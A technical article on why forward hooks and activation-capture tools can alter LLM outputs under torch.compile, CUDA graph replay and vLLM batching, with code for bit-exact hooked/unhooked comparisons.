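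The harmless hook points would differ on an engine that used the kernels from *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026). These kernels fuse a matrix multiplication in the MLP with the activation function that follows it, keep the intermediate values in fp32 registers, and convert to bf16 only at the final store. Capturing the multiplication's result before the activation function would add a rounding step. Captures on the residual stream need their own bf16 test on any engine, because engines often fuse the residual addition with the next normalization.

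vLLM adds fusions of its own during compilation, on top of Inductor's. vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* lists which operations each one combines and at which optimization level it turns on. Some apply only when the batch has few tokens, others only when it has many. A capture point could therefore break a fusion during prefill and have no effect during decode, or the reverse. A test on a single short prompt covers only one of these cases.

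### Graph breaks and hooks that never run

Older versions of `torch.compile` ignored module hooks. According to *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023; updated January 2026), the compiler now traces the code that calls a module's forward hooks. If a researcher registers a hook before compiling the model and doesn't change it later, the hook's operations become part of the compiled code.

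One exception is modules that the compiler treats as a single step without tracing their contents, such as convolutions and modules that are hard to trace. A hook on one of these causes a graph break. PyTorch ends the compiled graph before the module, runs the module outside it and starts another graph afterwards. Operations can't fuse across the break, and the module may switch from compiled kernels to eager ones. A hook on any module can also cause a break if it does something the compiler can't trace, such as writing to a file.

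A graph break alone can change the output, because compiled and eager versions of the same operation may give different results. In *Torch.compile _softmax in MultiheadAttention does not return same value as eager*, a PyTorch user traced a failed reproducibility test to the softmax in an attention module. A hook that moved that module out of the compiled graph could change the softmax's output even if the hook's body were empty. Compiling with `fullgraph=True` turns any graph break into an error, and setting the environment variable `TORCH_LOGS="graph_breaks,recompiles"` makes PyTorch print where breaks and recompilations happen.

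Compiled code is valid only for the conditions under which the compiler produced it, such as the dtype of the input. PyTorch checks these conditions with small tests called guards, and recompiles if one fails. But by default it has no guards for hooks, because checking every module's hooks on every call takes time. This makes the following comparison worthless:

```python
compiled = torch.compile(model)
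plain = compiled(tokens)
handle = model.layers[5].mlp.register_forward_hook(save_output)
hooked = compiled(tokens)
```

The first call compiles the model without a hook, and the second can reuse that compiled code even though a hook has since been added. If it does, the hook never runs, so the logits match and `captured` stays empty. A test should therefore also check that each hook recorded the expected number of tensors.

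Running the hooked model first causes a less obvious error. If the first call compiles the model with the hook, the compiled code can keep running the hook's operations after `handle.remove()`. The unhooked run then has the same extra rounding as the hooked one, so the two match even if the hook changes the model's output. The earlier check doesn't catch this error because `captured` isn't empty after the hooked run. The researcher can instead check that the unhooked run adds nothing to `captured`.

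Setting `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards = False` before compiling makes PyTorch detect hook changes and recompile. Constable warns that the extra guards slow the model down. Attaching and removing hooks many times can also make PyTorch reach its recompilation limit for a function, after which it runs that function in eager mode. For a single comparison, it is simpler to discard the compiled code with `torch.compiler.reset()`, change the hook, and compile again.

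Input length can also trigger recompilation. PyTorch may compile the model for the exact length of the first prompt, then compile a second version for variable lengths when a prompt of another length arrives. The two versions may contain different kernels, so the hooked and unhooked runs should process the same prompts in the same order after a reset. A control pair should go through the same reset, because recompiling alone may change the output if Inductor chooses kernels by timing them.

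### Hooks and CUDA graph replay

A CUDA graph removes Python from the forward pass in another way. PyTorch records the GPU operations of one run and then replays them for later inputs. The model doesn't have to go through `torch.compile` first, although the two often go together. Suppose the five-line hook from the beginning, which appends a clone to `captured`, is attached when this code runs:

```python
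graph = torch.cuda.CUDAGraph()
with torch.cuda.graph(graph):
    logits = model(tokens)

for prompt in prompts:
    tokens.copy_(prompt)
    graph.replay()
```

Python calls the hook during recording, so `captured` gains one tensor. Replays don't call the hook again, but they repeat the GPU copy that `clone()` added to the recording, and each replay writes the new activation to the same memory. After three prompts, the list still has one entry from the graph, which holds the third prompt's activation. The first two have been overwritten without warning. Cloning `captured[-1]` again after each replay saves all three.

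A hook attached after recording has no effect on the replays. Removing a hook after recording leaves its copy operation in the graph, so an unhooked run needs a new recording. A hook that calls `output.cpu()` normally stops the recording with an error, because the CPU can't wait for GPU results while PyTorch records. Serving software may avoid the error by running without replay. Yu and colleagues found that vLLM Hook, a plug-in that copies activations to the CPU during the forward pass, prevents CUDA graph replay and makes the engine much slower.

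Replaying a graph doesn't alone change the arithmetic, since the GPU runs the operations that PyTorch recorded. The engine in *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* stores 16 graphs by default, one per batch size, and runs any other sizes without replay. According to the paper, this changes which steps replay a graph, not what they compute. But other engines pad a batch to the nearest recorded size. If a hook turns off replay in such an engine, the batch may lose its padding, and the new shape can cause different kernels to run.

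DMI-Lib avoids losing records by installing its HookPoints before vLLM captures the graph. Each replay then runs the copy kernel, which writes to the next free part of the ring buffer instead of overwriting the last activation. If the user turns a HookPoint off before the run, it only passes its input along and adds no copy to the graph.

### Choosing a capture method

| Method | Preserves compiled graph? | Works under CUDA graph replay? | Preserves fused rounding? |
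|---|---|---|---|
| Forward hook registered before compilation | Usually, unless it causes a graph break | GPU copies repeat, Python code doesn't | Often, but needs testing |
| Custom copy operator | Yes | Yes, if it writes to fixed GPU memory | Depends on the capture point |
| PyTorch's in-graph printing tools | Yes | Needs testing | Needs testing |
| Compiler setting that imitates eager rounding | Yes | Yes | No, it changes the rounding on purpose |

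The simplest custom operator copies an activation into a buffer that the program has set aside:

```python
@torch.library.custom_op("capture::save", mutates_args={"buffer"})
def save(x: torch.Tensor, buffer: torch.Tensor) -> None:
    buffer.copy_(x)

mlp = model.layers[5].mlp
mlp.register_buffer("record", torch.empty(
    1, 10, 4096, dtype=torch.bfloat16, device="cuda"), persistent=False)

def hook(module, inputs, output):
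    save(output, module.record)

mlp.register_forward_hook(hook)
compiled = torch.compile(model, fullgraph=True)
```

Listing `buffer` in `mutates_args` marks it as written by the operator, so the compiler won't delete the call as unused code. The compiler assumes `x` stays unchanged because it isn't listed, and the programmer is responsible for making that true. Registering the buffer on the module gives it a fixed address, which CUDA graph replay needs. Its shape and dtype must match the activation, here 10 tokens of 4,096 bf16 numbers. Each forward pass overwrites the buffer, so the program has to copy its contents elsewhere between passes.

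DMI-Lib handles this storage automatically and can capture values inside a module, but it is still a research preview. The project's page, *DMI*, lists support for the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families. On vLLM, the tool currently requires `VLLM_DISABLE_COMPILE_CACHE=1`, which stops vLLM from reusing code compiled in an earlier session. The unhooked run should use the same setting.

PyTorch's *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile* describes three newer tools for inspecting values without graph breaks. `torch._higher_order_ops.print` prints a tensor during the forward pass, `leaf_function` hides a Python function from the compiler so that the function can write logs or compute norms, and a recipe called `install_debug_prints` adds printing to every module. Avoiding graph breaks doesn't guarantee bitwise identical output. A hidden function needs a real tensor as input, so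 it could force an intermediate value into memory, as DMI-Lib's operator does.

Several of PyTorch's examples use the backend `aot_eager`, which traces the model but runs the operations without Inductor's fused kernels. A printing tool that leaves the output unchanged under `aot_eager` could still change it under Inductor. The backends can also use different precision for the same multiplication. In *Inconsistent precision between PyTorch's built-in backends for the same device*, a developer found a case with 16-bit inputs and an fp32 result. Eager mode and Inductor computed in fp32, while `aot_eager` computed in 16 bits and converted the result afterwards.

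Inductor has a setting for imitating eager rounding, `torch._inductor.config.emulate_precision_casts`, which is off by default. When it is on, fused kernels round to the 16-bit format wherever the separate eager operations would have done so. The fused kernel for `f` then rounds `y` to 1 and returns 0 whether or not a hook captures `y`. However, this changes the unhooked model's output from what it was with the default setting.

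`emulate_precision_casts` is therefore most useful for diagnosis. If a hook changes the output under normal settings, but not when the runs with and without the hook both use this setting, extra rounding at the capture point is the likely cause. The setting doesn't control the order of addition, and it affects only code that Inductor generates, so it can't change the rounding inside a hand-written vLLM kernel.

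PyTorch's developers were still using the setting in mid-2026. *Enable emulate_precision_casts for mobilenetv2_100* turned it on for an image model that had failed an accuracy check when training in fp16 on an AMD GPU, and the model then passed. It had already passed in bf16 and fp32.

Inductor's thresholds for storing intermediate values are not a reliable substitute. In *How to turn off inlining / force materialization in TorchInductor during torch.compile?*, a user tried to put a cosine and a sine in separate kernels by setting `realize_reads_threshold` and `realize_opcount_threshold` to 0, but Inductor still put both in one kernel.

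## Hooks in serving engines

On a server, a hook that slows the engine or uses up memory can change which requests share a forward pass. This can affect a request's output even if the hook changes no values and adds no rounding step.

### How timing decides the batch

vLLM chooses a new batch before every forward pass, a method known as continuous batching. Answers differ in length, so waiting for a whole batch to finish would leave much of the GPU idle. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), which describes an interpretability system built on vLLM, explains that one pass can mix the prompts of new requests with the next tokens of requests already in progress. The engine lays out all these tokens as rows of a single tensor.

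Suppose request A is generating text alone and each pass takes 10 ms. Request B arrives after 15 ms with a 200-token prompt. If a hook makes each pass take 20 ms, B arrives in time to join A's second pass, which it would otherwise have missed.

| | A's second pass starts | Requests in that pass | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hook | 10 ms | A | 1 |
| Hook adds 10 ms per pass | 20 ms | A and B | 201 |

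A's input to the second pass is the same in both cases. But ordinary kernels are not batch-invariant, so the last bits of A's logits may change, and this may change the next token if the top candidates are nearly tied.

Delays also make batches larger on average. By Little's law, the average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate times the average time per request. If four requests arrive per second and each takes 5 seconds, an average of 20 are in progress. If a hook stretches each request to 7.5 seconds, the average rises to 30.

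Even a fast capture tool can change the batches. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests on vLLM, DMI-Lib raised the time per output token for Llama-3.1-8B from 7.0 to 7.3 ms. Over 500 tokens, this adds 150 ms, long enough for two or three new requests to arrive at a server that receives 16 per second. Capture code can also speed a model up. Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some of Blum and colleagues' tools attached, which they traced to a change in memory alignment.

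### How memory decides the batch

An engine can run a request only if the KV cache has room for its keys and values. A capture tool that reserves GPU memory before the engine sizes its cache leaves room for fewer requests. If a hook allocates memory after that, it is more likely to cause an out-of-memory error.

Blum and colleagues measured this effect with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that turn an activation into a long list of more interpretable features. The five SAEs they attached to Llama-3.1-70B took up 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs. The engine ran about 35 requests at once with the SAEs active, and about 50 after OrigaMI switched them off and returned their memory to the KV cache. They used unusually long requests, with 6,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens, to put pressure on the cache.

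When the SAEs came back on, the engine had to preempt 15 running requests. It set them aside to free memory and recomputed their keys and values when they resumed. Recomputation can process many tokens in one pass, even if the model first generated them one at a time. This changes the tensor shapes, so the recomputed keys and values may differ from the originals in their last bits, even though the request continues from the same text.

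### What the measured costs establish

Yu and colleagues compared several tools for capturing activations, all set to move the activations to CPU memory. One was NNsight, a Python library for inspecting and editing a model's internals.

| Tool | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch forward hooks | 500 requests offline, Hugging Face | 34.0–59.8% overhead |
| NNsight | Same | 54.1–71.2% overhead |
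| DMI-Lib | Same | 0.4–6.8% overhead |
| vLLM Hook, first version | vLLM, one request per second | Median time to first token 10–15 times the baseline |
| DMI-Lib | Largest batch for compiled Qwen3-14B, Hugging Face | 116 requests instead of 124 |

The offline tests used seven hooks per layer, or 252 in Qwen3-4B. The ratio for vLLM Hook comes from times of 152–252 ms against baselines of 12–34 ms, so it is at most about 7 for the model with the slowest baseline. In the last test, DMI-Lib's buffer took 2 GB of an 80 GB GPU. Without compilation, the largest batch fell only from 183 to 180.

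These figures measure delay and memory use, but they don't show whether the hooks changed any tokens. The Hugging Face tests ran batches of a fixed size, so a slow hook could delay a batch but not change which requests were in it. Only the vLLM Hook figure comes from an engine that regroups requests at every step, and Yu and colleagues measured speed in that test but did not compare the generated text.

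Each step of the chain has good support: hooks cause delay, buffers reduce the number of concurrent requests, and Thinking Machines showed that batch size changes bits. But none of these experiments traced a changed token back to a batch that a read-only hook had altered, so the chain as a whole is an inference. A direct test would log the contents of every batch on a loaded server, with and without the hook, then repeat both runs in a batch-invariant mode. If batching is the cause, the difference in output should disappear there.

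Blum and colleagues report that OrigaMI's output matches ordinary vLLM's token for token when none of its tools steers the model. They don't describe the prompts or the server load used in this check. Two unhooked runs often differ under heavy traffic, so a match under light load would be weak evidence of a match on a busy server. Tokens can also match when the logits aren't bitwise identical.

### Turning off CUDA graphs can change the shapes

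Some capture tools require the engine to run without CUDA graph replay, because Python hooks don't run during a replay. Turning off replay can change the shapes of the model's tensors even when the engine is processing only one request.

A CUDA graph works only for the tensor shapes it was recorded with, so vLLM records graphs for a preset list of sizes. According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, each batch uses the smallest recorded graph that covers it, and runs without a graph if none fits. vLLM pads a batch that is smaller than its graph. In the source code, the function that chooses the graph returns the recorded size if it finds a suitable one, and the exact number of tokens otherwise.

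Suppose the engine has recorded graphs for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, and each request is generating one token per pass:

| Requests | Rows with CUDA graphs | Rows without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 16 | 9 |

With five requests, turning off the graphs reduces the matrix multiplications from eight rows to five, so the library may use a different kernel. vLLM's documentation confirms the change of shape but reports no test of whether the output bits change.

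With graphs on, padding can also keep the number of rows in the multiplications the same when the batch size changes. For example, batches of five and six requests are both padded to eight rows, so a sixth request may not affect the other five. Without graphs, every arrival changes the number of rows. A tool that turns off graphs can therefore make the output more sensitive to the delays it causes.

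A test with a single request can miss this because generation then uses one row with or without graphs. Only the prompt's shape might change, for example from 16 rows to 13.

vLLM has separate settings for graphs and compilation:

```
vllm serve MODEL
vllm serve MODEL -cc.cudagraph_mode=NONE
vllm serve MODEL --enforce-eager
```

The second command turns off only CUDA graphs. The third also turns off `torch.compile`, so it can change both the shapes and where the model rounds. If a capture tool requires `--enforce-eager`, the unhooked baseline needs it too. Comparing unhooked runs under all three commands shows how much the settings alone change the output.

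### Capture tools for vLLM

How much a tool delays the engine depends largely on where it first copies a captured activation. A copy within GPU memory is fast and can be part of a CUDA graph, while a copy to the CPU may delay the next operation.

| Tool | Where it copies activations | Execution mode | Reported check of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's hidden-state extraction | GPU, in a dummy model's KV cache, then disk | Uses the speculative decoding path | None |
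| vLLM-Lens | CPU memory | PyTorch hooks, effect on CUDA graphs not stated | None |
| vLLM Hook, first version | CPU memory | No CUDA graph replay | None |
| vLLM Hook, version 1 | Fixed GPU buffers by default | CUDA graphs by default | None |
| DMI-Lib | GPU ring buffer, then CPU | CUDA graphs, with vLLM's compile cache off | Bitwise, for one small model |
| OrigaMI | GPU buffers, then CPU if needed | CUDA graphs | Tokens match ordinary vLLM without steering |

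vLLM's own feature makes the engine treat the capture as speculative decoding. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that a dummy draft model receives the hidden states (each layer's output for each token) and stores them in its own KV cache instead of proposing useful tokens. A separate component then saves them. The first version of this component writes to disk and blocks the engine while it does so.

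The stored states take up memory that could hold other requests. States from four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB for 8,000 tokens. The model's keys and values take about 147 kB per token in a 16-bit format, and the four captured layers add about 33 kB, or 22%.

The speculative setting may also change shapes during generation. In speculative decoding, vLLM normally processes one token plus the proposed tokens for each request. The example command sets one proposed token, so if the dummy model follows the same rule, each request takes two rows per step instead of one. This matters little in the recommended use, because the feature saves only prompt tokens and Schmitt-Ulms advises users to generate only one token.

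vLLM-Lens takes a more familiar approach. According to Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, the plug-in installs PyTorch hooks, works out which rows belong to each request, and copies only the rows that a user asked for. It moves them to CPU memory and compresses them without loss. The compression protects the record, but the copying can still delay the model. A user should also check which mode the engine is in and whether the record contains every expected token.

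The delays that Yu and colleagues measured in vLLM Hook apply only to its first version. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a redesign that puts the capture operations inside the engine's CUDA graphs and uses PyTorch hooks only in eager mode. They write that capture leaves generation "intact" but report no comparison of hooked and unhooked output.

The project page for the first version of IBM's *vLLM.hook* describes its captured hidden states as "numerically equivalent" to those from vLLM's own capture feature. This is a useful check of the recordings, but it doesn't show that either tool left the model's output unchanged, because the recordings could still agree if both tools caused the same extra rounding.

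DMI-Lib is the only tool in the table with a published bitwise comparison for each capture point, which found changes when the tool captured queries and keys in bf16. The comparison doesn't cover a busy server, where the tool's handling of a full buffer also matters. When the buffer is full, DMI-Lib by default delays the next pass until it has moved enough data to the CPU. Users can set it to skip some requests instead, which cut the overhead from 692.0% to 55.8% in one overload test but left records missing.

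To capture attention scores, OrigaMI replaces the FlashAttention kernel with its own version, FlashInspect, which exports the scores above a chosen threshold. Like any change of attention kernel, this may change the output bits, so it needs a separate check. Blum and colleagues also acknowledge that capturing some intermediate values breaks fusions.

### One request at a time, or a batch-invariant mode

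To send one request at a time through vLLM's Python interface, a researcher has to call `generate` separately for each prompt, because the engine will batch a list:

```python
params = SamplingParams(temperature=0, max_tokens=200)

together = llm.generate(prompts, params)
one_by_one = [llm.generate([p], params)[0] for p in prompts]
```

When no other requests are waiting, a delay caused by the hook can't change which requests share a forward pass. The hook can still change the output through extra rounding or a different execution mode, so this setup is useful for testing the capture code itself. It is slow for large datasets, and its output may not match what the model produced for the same prompts on a busy server.

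If requests have to share the GPU, the runs with and without the hook both need a batch-invariant mode that covers every operation in the model. If the hook still changes the output, batching and padding are unlikely to be the cause, and the researcher can check the capture points.

### Replaying served tokens through a hooked model

A researcher who wants to study text from a live server can leave that server unhooked, save the token IDs, and run them through a separate hooked engine later:

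```python
served = llm.generate([prompt], params)[0]
ids = list(served.prompt_token_ids) + list(served.outputs[0].token_ids)

replay = hooked_llm.generate(
    [{"prompt_token_ids": ids}],
    SamplingParams(temperature=0, max_tokens=1, prompt_logprobs=1))
```

The hook can't have influenced the served text, because it wasn't attached when the server generated that text. vLLM's extraction feature saves activations only for prompt tokens, so a replay is also the way to get them for generated tokens.

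However, these activations come from the replay, not the original run. The server computed the generated tokens one at a time, in batches that changed with traffic. The replay processes them together as a prompt, with different tensor shapes and often different kernels. The two sets of activations should normally be close, but there is no reason to expect them to match bit for bit. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can occasionally send a token to a different expert, which may change that token's activations much more.

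The replay should use saved token IDs rather than text, because a model may have generated "unable" as "un" and "able" while the tokenizer encodes it as a single token. Prefix caching should also be off in the hooked engine. Otherwise the engine may reuse stored keys and values for part of the sequence, and the hook will record nothing for those tokens.

The replay's final activation has no counterpart in an ordinary decoding run. If a 10-token prompt led to five generated tokens, the server ran the model on only 14 of the 15 tokens, because it stopped after choosing the last one. The replay runs the model on all 15.

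The option `prompt_logprobs=1` gives a rough check on how closely the replay follows the original. For each position, it returns the log probabilities of the replay's most likely token and of the token in the sequence. If the server ran at temperature 0, the two tokens should nearly always match in the generated text. Isolated mismatches between nearly tied tokens are consistent with ordinary rounding differences. Frequent mismatches or large gaps in log probability suggest that the replay used different weights, settings or token IDs.

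Using the same engine for the replay also avoids errors caused by differences between engines. Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between hidden states from Transformers and vLLM can cause bugs when researchers capture them in one and serve the model in the other. A probe whose score is close to its decision threshold could then give a different answer on the replay than it would have during the served run.

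## Run the bit-for-bit comparison

A complete test of a hook runs the same model four times on the same tokens. U1 and U2 are runs without the hook, H is a run with it attached, and U3 is a run after the researcher removes it.

| Comparison | If the bits match | If they differ |
|---|---|---|
| U1 and U2 | The setup reproduces itself | Something other than the hook varies, so the result for H has no clear meaning yet |
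| U1 and H | The hook left this output unchanged | The hook, or something that changed along with it, altered the output |
| U1 and U3 | The model works as it did before | The hook left a lasting change in the weights, buffers or caches, or the setup drifted during the test |

U3 can reveal damage that H misses. Suppose the author of this hook wants to save a layer's weights, rescaled to unit length, alongside its output:

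```python
def save_relative(module, inputs, output):
    w = module.weight.detach()
    w /= w.norm()
    captured.append((output.detach().clone(), w.clone()))
```

The tensor returned by `detach()` shares memory with the original, so `/=` rescales the model's own weights. But PyTorch calls the hook after `forward()`, when the layer has already used the correct weights. In a test with one forward pass, H therefore matches U1 exactly, and the rescaled weights first affect the output in U3.

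If H and U3 match each other but not U1, the hook may have changed the model permanently, or a library may have switched kernels partway through the test. Repeating the sequence in a new process, without attaching the hook in the third run, helps distinguish these causes.

### The four runs in code

The code below is for a Hugging Face model on a GPU, with the determinism settings from the earlier control-pair script. `run` performs one run and keeps everything that the comparison needs:

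```python
import torch
from transformers import DynamicCache

def keep(x):
    return x.detach().to("cpu", copy=True)

def run(model, prompt, continuation):
    torch.manual_seed(0)
    cache = DynamicCache(config=model.config)
    record = {}
    with torch.no_grad():
        for i, ids in enumerate([prompt, *continuation.split(1, dim=1)]):
            out = model(ids, past_key_values=cache, use_cache=True)
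            record[f"logits {i}"] = keep(out.logits)
    for n, layer in enumerate(cache.layers):
        record[f"keys {n}"] = keep(layer.keys)
        record[f"values {n}"] = keep(layer.values)
    record["cpu rng"] = torch.get_rng_state()
    record["gpu rng"] = torch.cuda.get_rng_state()
    return record
```

The first pass through the loop processes the whole prompt (prefill), and each later pass processes one more token (decode). Every run starts with a new KV cache. The code is written for batches whose prompts have equal length. A padded batch needs an attention mask that grows by one column per step, as in the generation loop in Hugging Face's *Caching*.

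`continuation` holds tokens the researcher saved beforehand, and every run receives these instead of generating its own. Otherwise, one changed token in H would change the text the model continues from, and that change would cause all later differences.

The last two entries are the states of PyTorch's random number generators. Comparing them shows whether a hook draws random numbers. The logits can't show this here because `run` doesn't sample any tokens.

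The rest of the script performs the runs in order:

```python
model.eval()
continuation = model.generate(
    prompt, do_sample=False, max_new_tokens=32)[:, prompt.shape[1]:]
run(model, prompt, continuation)          # warm-up, discarded

U1 = run(model, prompt, continuation)
U2 = run(model, prompt, continuation)

captured.clear()
handles = attach_hooks(model)
try:
    H = run(model, prompt, continuation)
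finally:
    for handle in handles:
        handle.remove()
U3 = run(model, prompt, continuation)

passes = 1 + continuation.shape[1]
assert len(captured) == len(handles)
assert all(len(xs) == passes for xs in captured.values())
```

`attach_hooks` is a placeholder for the code under test. It registers the hooks and returns their handles. Each hook appends its tensors to a list in `captured`, as the safe hook does. The warm-up run lets libraries load kernels, time alternative kernels and reserve memory before the measured runs. The final assertions check that every hook ran once per forward pass in H and that none ran in U3.

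### Why every run needs the same loaded model

Loading the same checkpoint in two ways can produce models with different outputs. Bakshi (2025), in *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*, loaded one copy of SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, directly in bf16. Bakshi loaded the other copy without specifying a dtype and then called `.to(torch.bfloat16)`.

All 273 tensors in the two models' state dictionaries, which hold the saved weights, matched. Yet on the three-token prompt "Gravity is", only 34.6% of the logits were equal. The average difference grew through most of the network, and the largest single difference at the last of the 30 layers was 6.0. In the first layer, the query, key and value projections gave identical results in both models, but the projection that follows attention did not. Bakshi does not determine the cause.

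A GitHub bug report about a different model, Llama-3.2-1B, describes a probable cause. The training library DeepSpeed called `bfloat16()` on the whole model, which converts both the weights and the buffers (tensors that a module stores but doesn't train). One buffer, `inv_freq`, sets how fast the rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys as the position increases. The Transformers library keeps this buffer in fp32 even in a bf16 model. When the reporter restored the fp32 values, all the logits matched.

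Comparing state dictionaries can't reveal this, because they have not included `inv_freq` since Transformers 4.32.0. In *Unexpected `inv_freq` buffers in the checkpoint*, sadra-barikbin reports discovering the change when an older checkpoint failed to load.

Bakshi's printed logits fit the explanation. The rotation angle is the position times the frequency, so at position 0 it is zero whatever the frequency. The first token can also attend only to itself, so its logits should match exactly. They make up a third of the total, so chance matches among the other two tokens would account for just over one percentage point of the 34.6% that match. In Bakshi's printout, which shows six logits per token, all six match for the first token and only one of twelve for the other two.

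The error grows with position. A frequency of 0.1 becomes 0.10009765625 in bf16, so at position 1,000 the angle is off by 0.098 radians, almost 6 degrees. A later change to DeepSpeed, *Mixed-precision*, keeps buffers in their loaded dtype by default because the rounded frequencies made logits diverge on long texts.

Someone who used one of Bakshi's copies for the hooked run and the other for the baseline would have wrongly attributed a difference of 6.0 to the hook. If both runs use the same model object, only the hook changes between them. If a capture tool has to load its own copy, the unhooked runs should use that copy too, with capture turned off.

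### Comparing bits instead of numbers

PyTorch's ordinary equality compares numeric values instead of bits, so it treats +0 and −0 as equal and NaN as unequal to itself. It would miss the change if a hook returned `output + 0`, which turns every −0 into +0. It would also report a difference between a control pair with the same NaN in the same place.

Thinking Machines checked repeated matrix multiplications by subtracting the results and testing whether the largest difference was zero. This works for ordinary finite numbers, but it treats +0 and −0 as equal, and it fails when both tensors contain the same infinity, because infinity minus infinity is NaN.

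The solution is to read the same bytes as integers. According to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.view*, calling `view` with a dtype returns a tensor with the same data under a different dtype. A 16-bit format needs a 16-bit integer type, and fp32 needs a 32-bit one:

```python
INTS = {1: torch.uint8, 2: torch.int16, 4: torch.int32, 8: torch.int64}

def bits(x):
    return x.view(INTS[x.element_size()])

def same(a, b):
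    return (a.dtype == b.dtype and a.shape == b.shape
            and torch.equal(bits(a), bits(b)))

def differences(a, b):
    assert a.keys() == b.keys()
    return [name for name in a if not same(a[name], b[name])]
```

`differences(U1, H)` returns the names of the entries that don't match, and an empty list means every bit agrees. The dtype check is necessary because bf16 and fp16 tensors both become 16-bit integers, and the same bits represent different numbers in the two formats.

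The integer tensor shares memory with the original. In PyTorch's example, writing 1,000,000,000 into the integer view changes the first number of the fp32 tensor from 0.9482 to 0.0047. `same` only reads the CPU copies that `keep` made.

For bf16, the three methods give these results:

| Values | Ordinary equality | `assert_close` with default settings | Bits as integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.0078125 | Different | Close | 16256 and 16257: different |
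| +0 and −0 | Equal | Close | 0 and −32768: different |
| NaN and a copy of it | Different | Not close | 32704 and 32704: same |

For long prompts or many configurations, storing every tensor takes a lot of memory. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens produces 300 MB of bf16 logits for a 1,000-token prompt. A researcher can store a hash instead, a short value computed from all the bytes:

```python
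import hashlib

def fingerprint(x):
    raw = keep(x).reshape(-1).view(torch.uint8).numpy()
    return str(x.dtype), tuple(x.shape), hashlib.sha256(raw).hexdigest()

def model_state(model):
    tensors = [*model.named_parameters(), *model.named_buffers()]
    return {name: fingerprint(x) for name, x in tensors}
```

Two different tensors have a negligible chance of having the same SHA-256 hash. But a hash can't show where two tensors differ or by how much, so after a mismatch the researcher has to repeat the runs and save the tensors.

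Calling `model_state` after the warm-up and again after U3 also strengthens the check for lasting changes, because U3 alone reveals only changes that affect the chosen prompt. If a hook overwrote the embedding of a token that doesn't occur in the prompt, U3 would still match U1, but the fingerprints would differ. `named_buffers()` includes buffers that the state dictionary omits, such as `inv_freq`.

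PyTorch's built-in hash is weaker. According to PyTorch's *torch.hash_tensor*, it converts each element to 64 bits and combines the elements with XOR. Order doesn't affect the result of XOR, and two equal values cancel, so the tensors [1, 2] and [2, 1] get the same hash, and [3, 3] and [7, 7] both get 0.

### Why tokens and tolerances are too weak

Many tests compare only the tokens generated at temperature 0, so whether they detect a numerical change depends on how soon the top two candidate tokens nearly tie. monishver11's notes on the speculative decoding failure in vLLM quote a developer who needed a 600-token test to see the failure with PyTorch 2.9, while 50 tokens were enough with PyTorch 2.10. A 100-token test would probably have passed with the older version.

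Another common choice is `torch.testing.assert_close`, which accepts two numbers if

|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol · |expected|

The default bf16 tolerances in PyTorch's *torch.testing* are rtol = 1.6e-2 and atol = 1e-5, so a difference of 1.6% passes. Neighbouring bf16 values are at most 0.78% apart (except for extremely small numbers), so any element can move by one or two representable values without failing the check. drisspg (2025) calculated that the bf16 tolerance is about four times the largest relative error from a single rounding, but could not find where PyTorch's figures came from.

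The tolerance can even hide a changed token. Suppose the two highest logits are 20.125 and 20 in the unhooked run, and the hooked run swaps them. Each logit changes by 0.125, well below the allowed 0.32, so `assert_close` passes, but greedy decoding picks the other token.

Setting `rtol=0, atol=0`, as PyTorch suggests, makes `assert_close` check for equality. The check still treats +0 and −0 as equal, and it rejects matching NaNs unless the caller sets `equal_nan=True`. Nonzero tolerances are useful for judging how much a difference matters once the runs are known to differ.

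### The KV cache as a per-layer check

Matching logits don't prove that every intermediate value matched. You can't check this by comparing each layer's activations in the hooked and unhooked runs, because reading them in the unhooked run would require a hook.

The KV cache solves part of this problem, because the model fills it without a hook and `run` copies it only after the last forward pass. In Transformers, `cache.layers[n].keys` and `cache.layers[n].values` each have the shape batch size × heads × tokens × head dimension. A 28-layer model therefore provides 56 tensors that record the computation at 28 depths.

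The position of the first mismatch narrows down where a change entered. A layer computes its keys and values before its attention and MLP run. If a hook on layer 5's MLP changes the MLP's output, the keys and values of layers 0 to 5 still match, and the first mismatch usually appears in layer 6.

Comparing keys and values separately gives more detail, because Transformers' Llama code applies the rotary rotation to keys before caching them and never applies it to values. If `inv_freq` caused Bakshi's discrepancy, the first layer's cached values should match in the two models, but its cached keys should differ from the second token onwards. A hook on the key projection runs before the rotation, which would explain why Bakshi's hooks found no difference there.

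For one kind of capture, the cache can also confirm that the record is correct. In the same Llama code, the cached values are the output of the value projection in a different arrangement. A hook on `v_proj` in layer 5 that stores its tensors under the name `"v5"` should therefore record exactly what the unhooked model stored:

```python
recorded = keep(captured["v5"][0])
stored = U1["values 5"][:, :, :prompt.shape[1]]
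assert same(recorded, stored.transpose(1, 2).flatten(2))
```

Comparing KV caches can miss several kinds of change. The cache contains nothing computed after the last layer's keys and values, so a change in that layer's attention or MLP appears only in the logits. `run` therefore keeps the logits at every prompt position, not just the last. A normalization layer can also remove a change before it reaches the keys. LayerNorm removes a shift in the mean, and RMSNorm almost entirely cancels a doubling of every number. Very small changes can disappear when the model rounds the keys and values to bf16.

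Layers with sliding-window attention drop older tokens from the cache, so a change to a dropped token may not show up in that layer's cache. Models without attention, such as Mamba, keep other kinds of state, which the code would have to read instead.

In eager mode, running PyTorch's DebugMode with and without the hook can narrow a mismatch down to one operation. According to the PyTorch tutorial *DebugMode*, it records the operations that PyTorch dispatches and can add a hash of the tensors in every call. DebugMode could itself change the output, so the logits from a run with it should first match those of U1. Matching hashes also don't prove that two tensors are bit-identical. According to PyTorch, the default hash is a norm with p = 1, the sum of the absolute values, which is the same for [1, −2] and [−1, 2].

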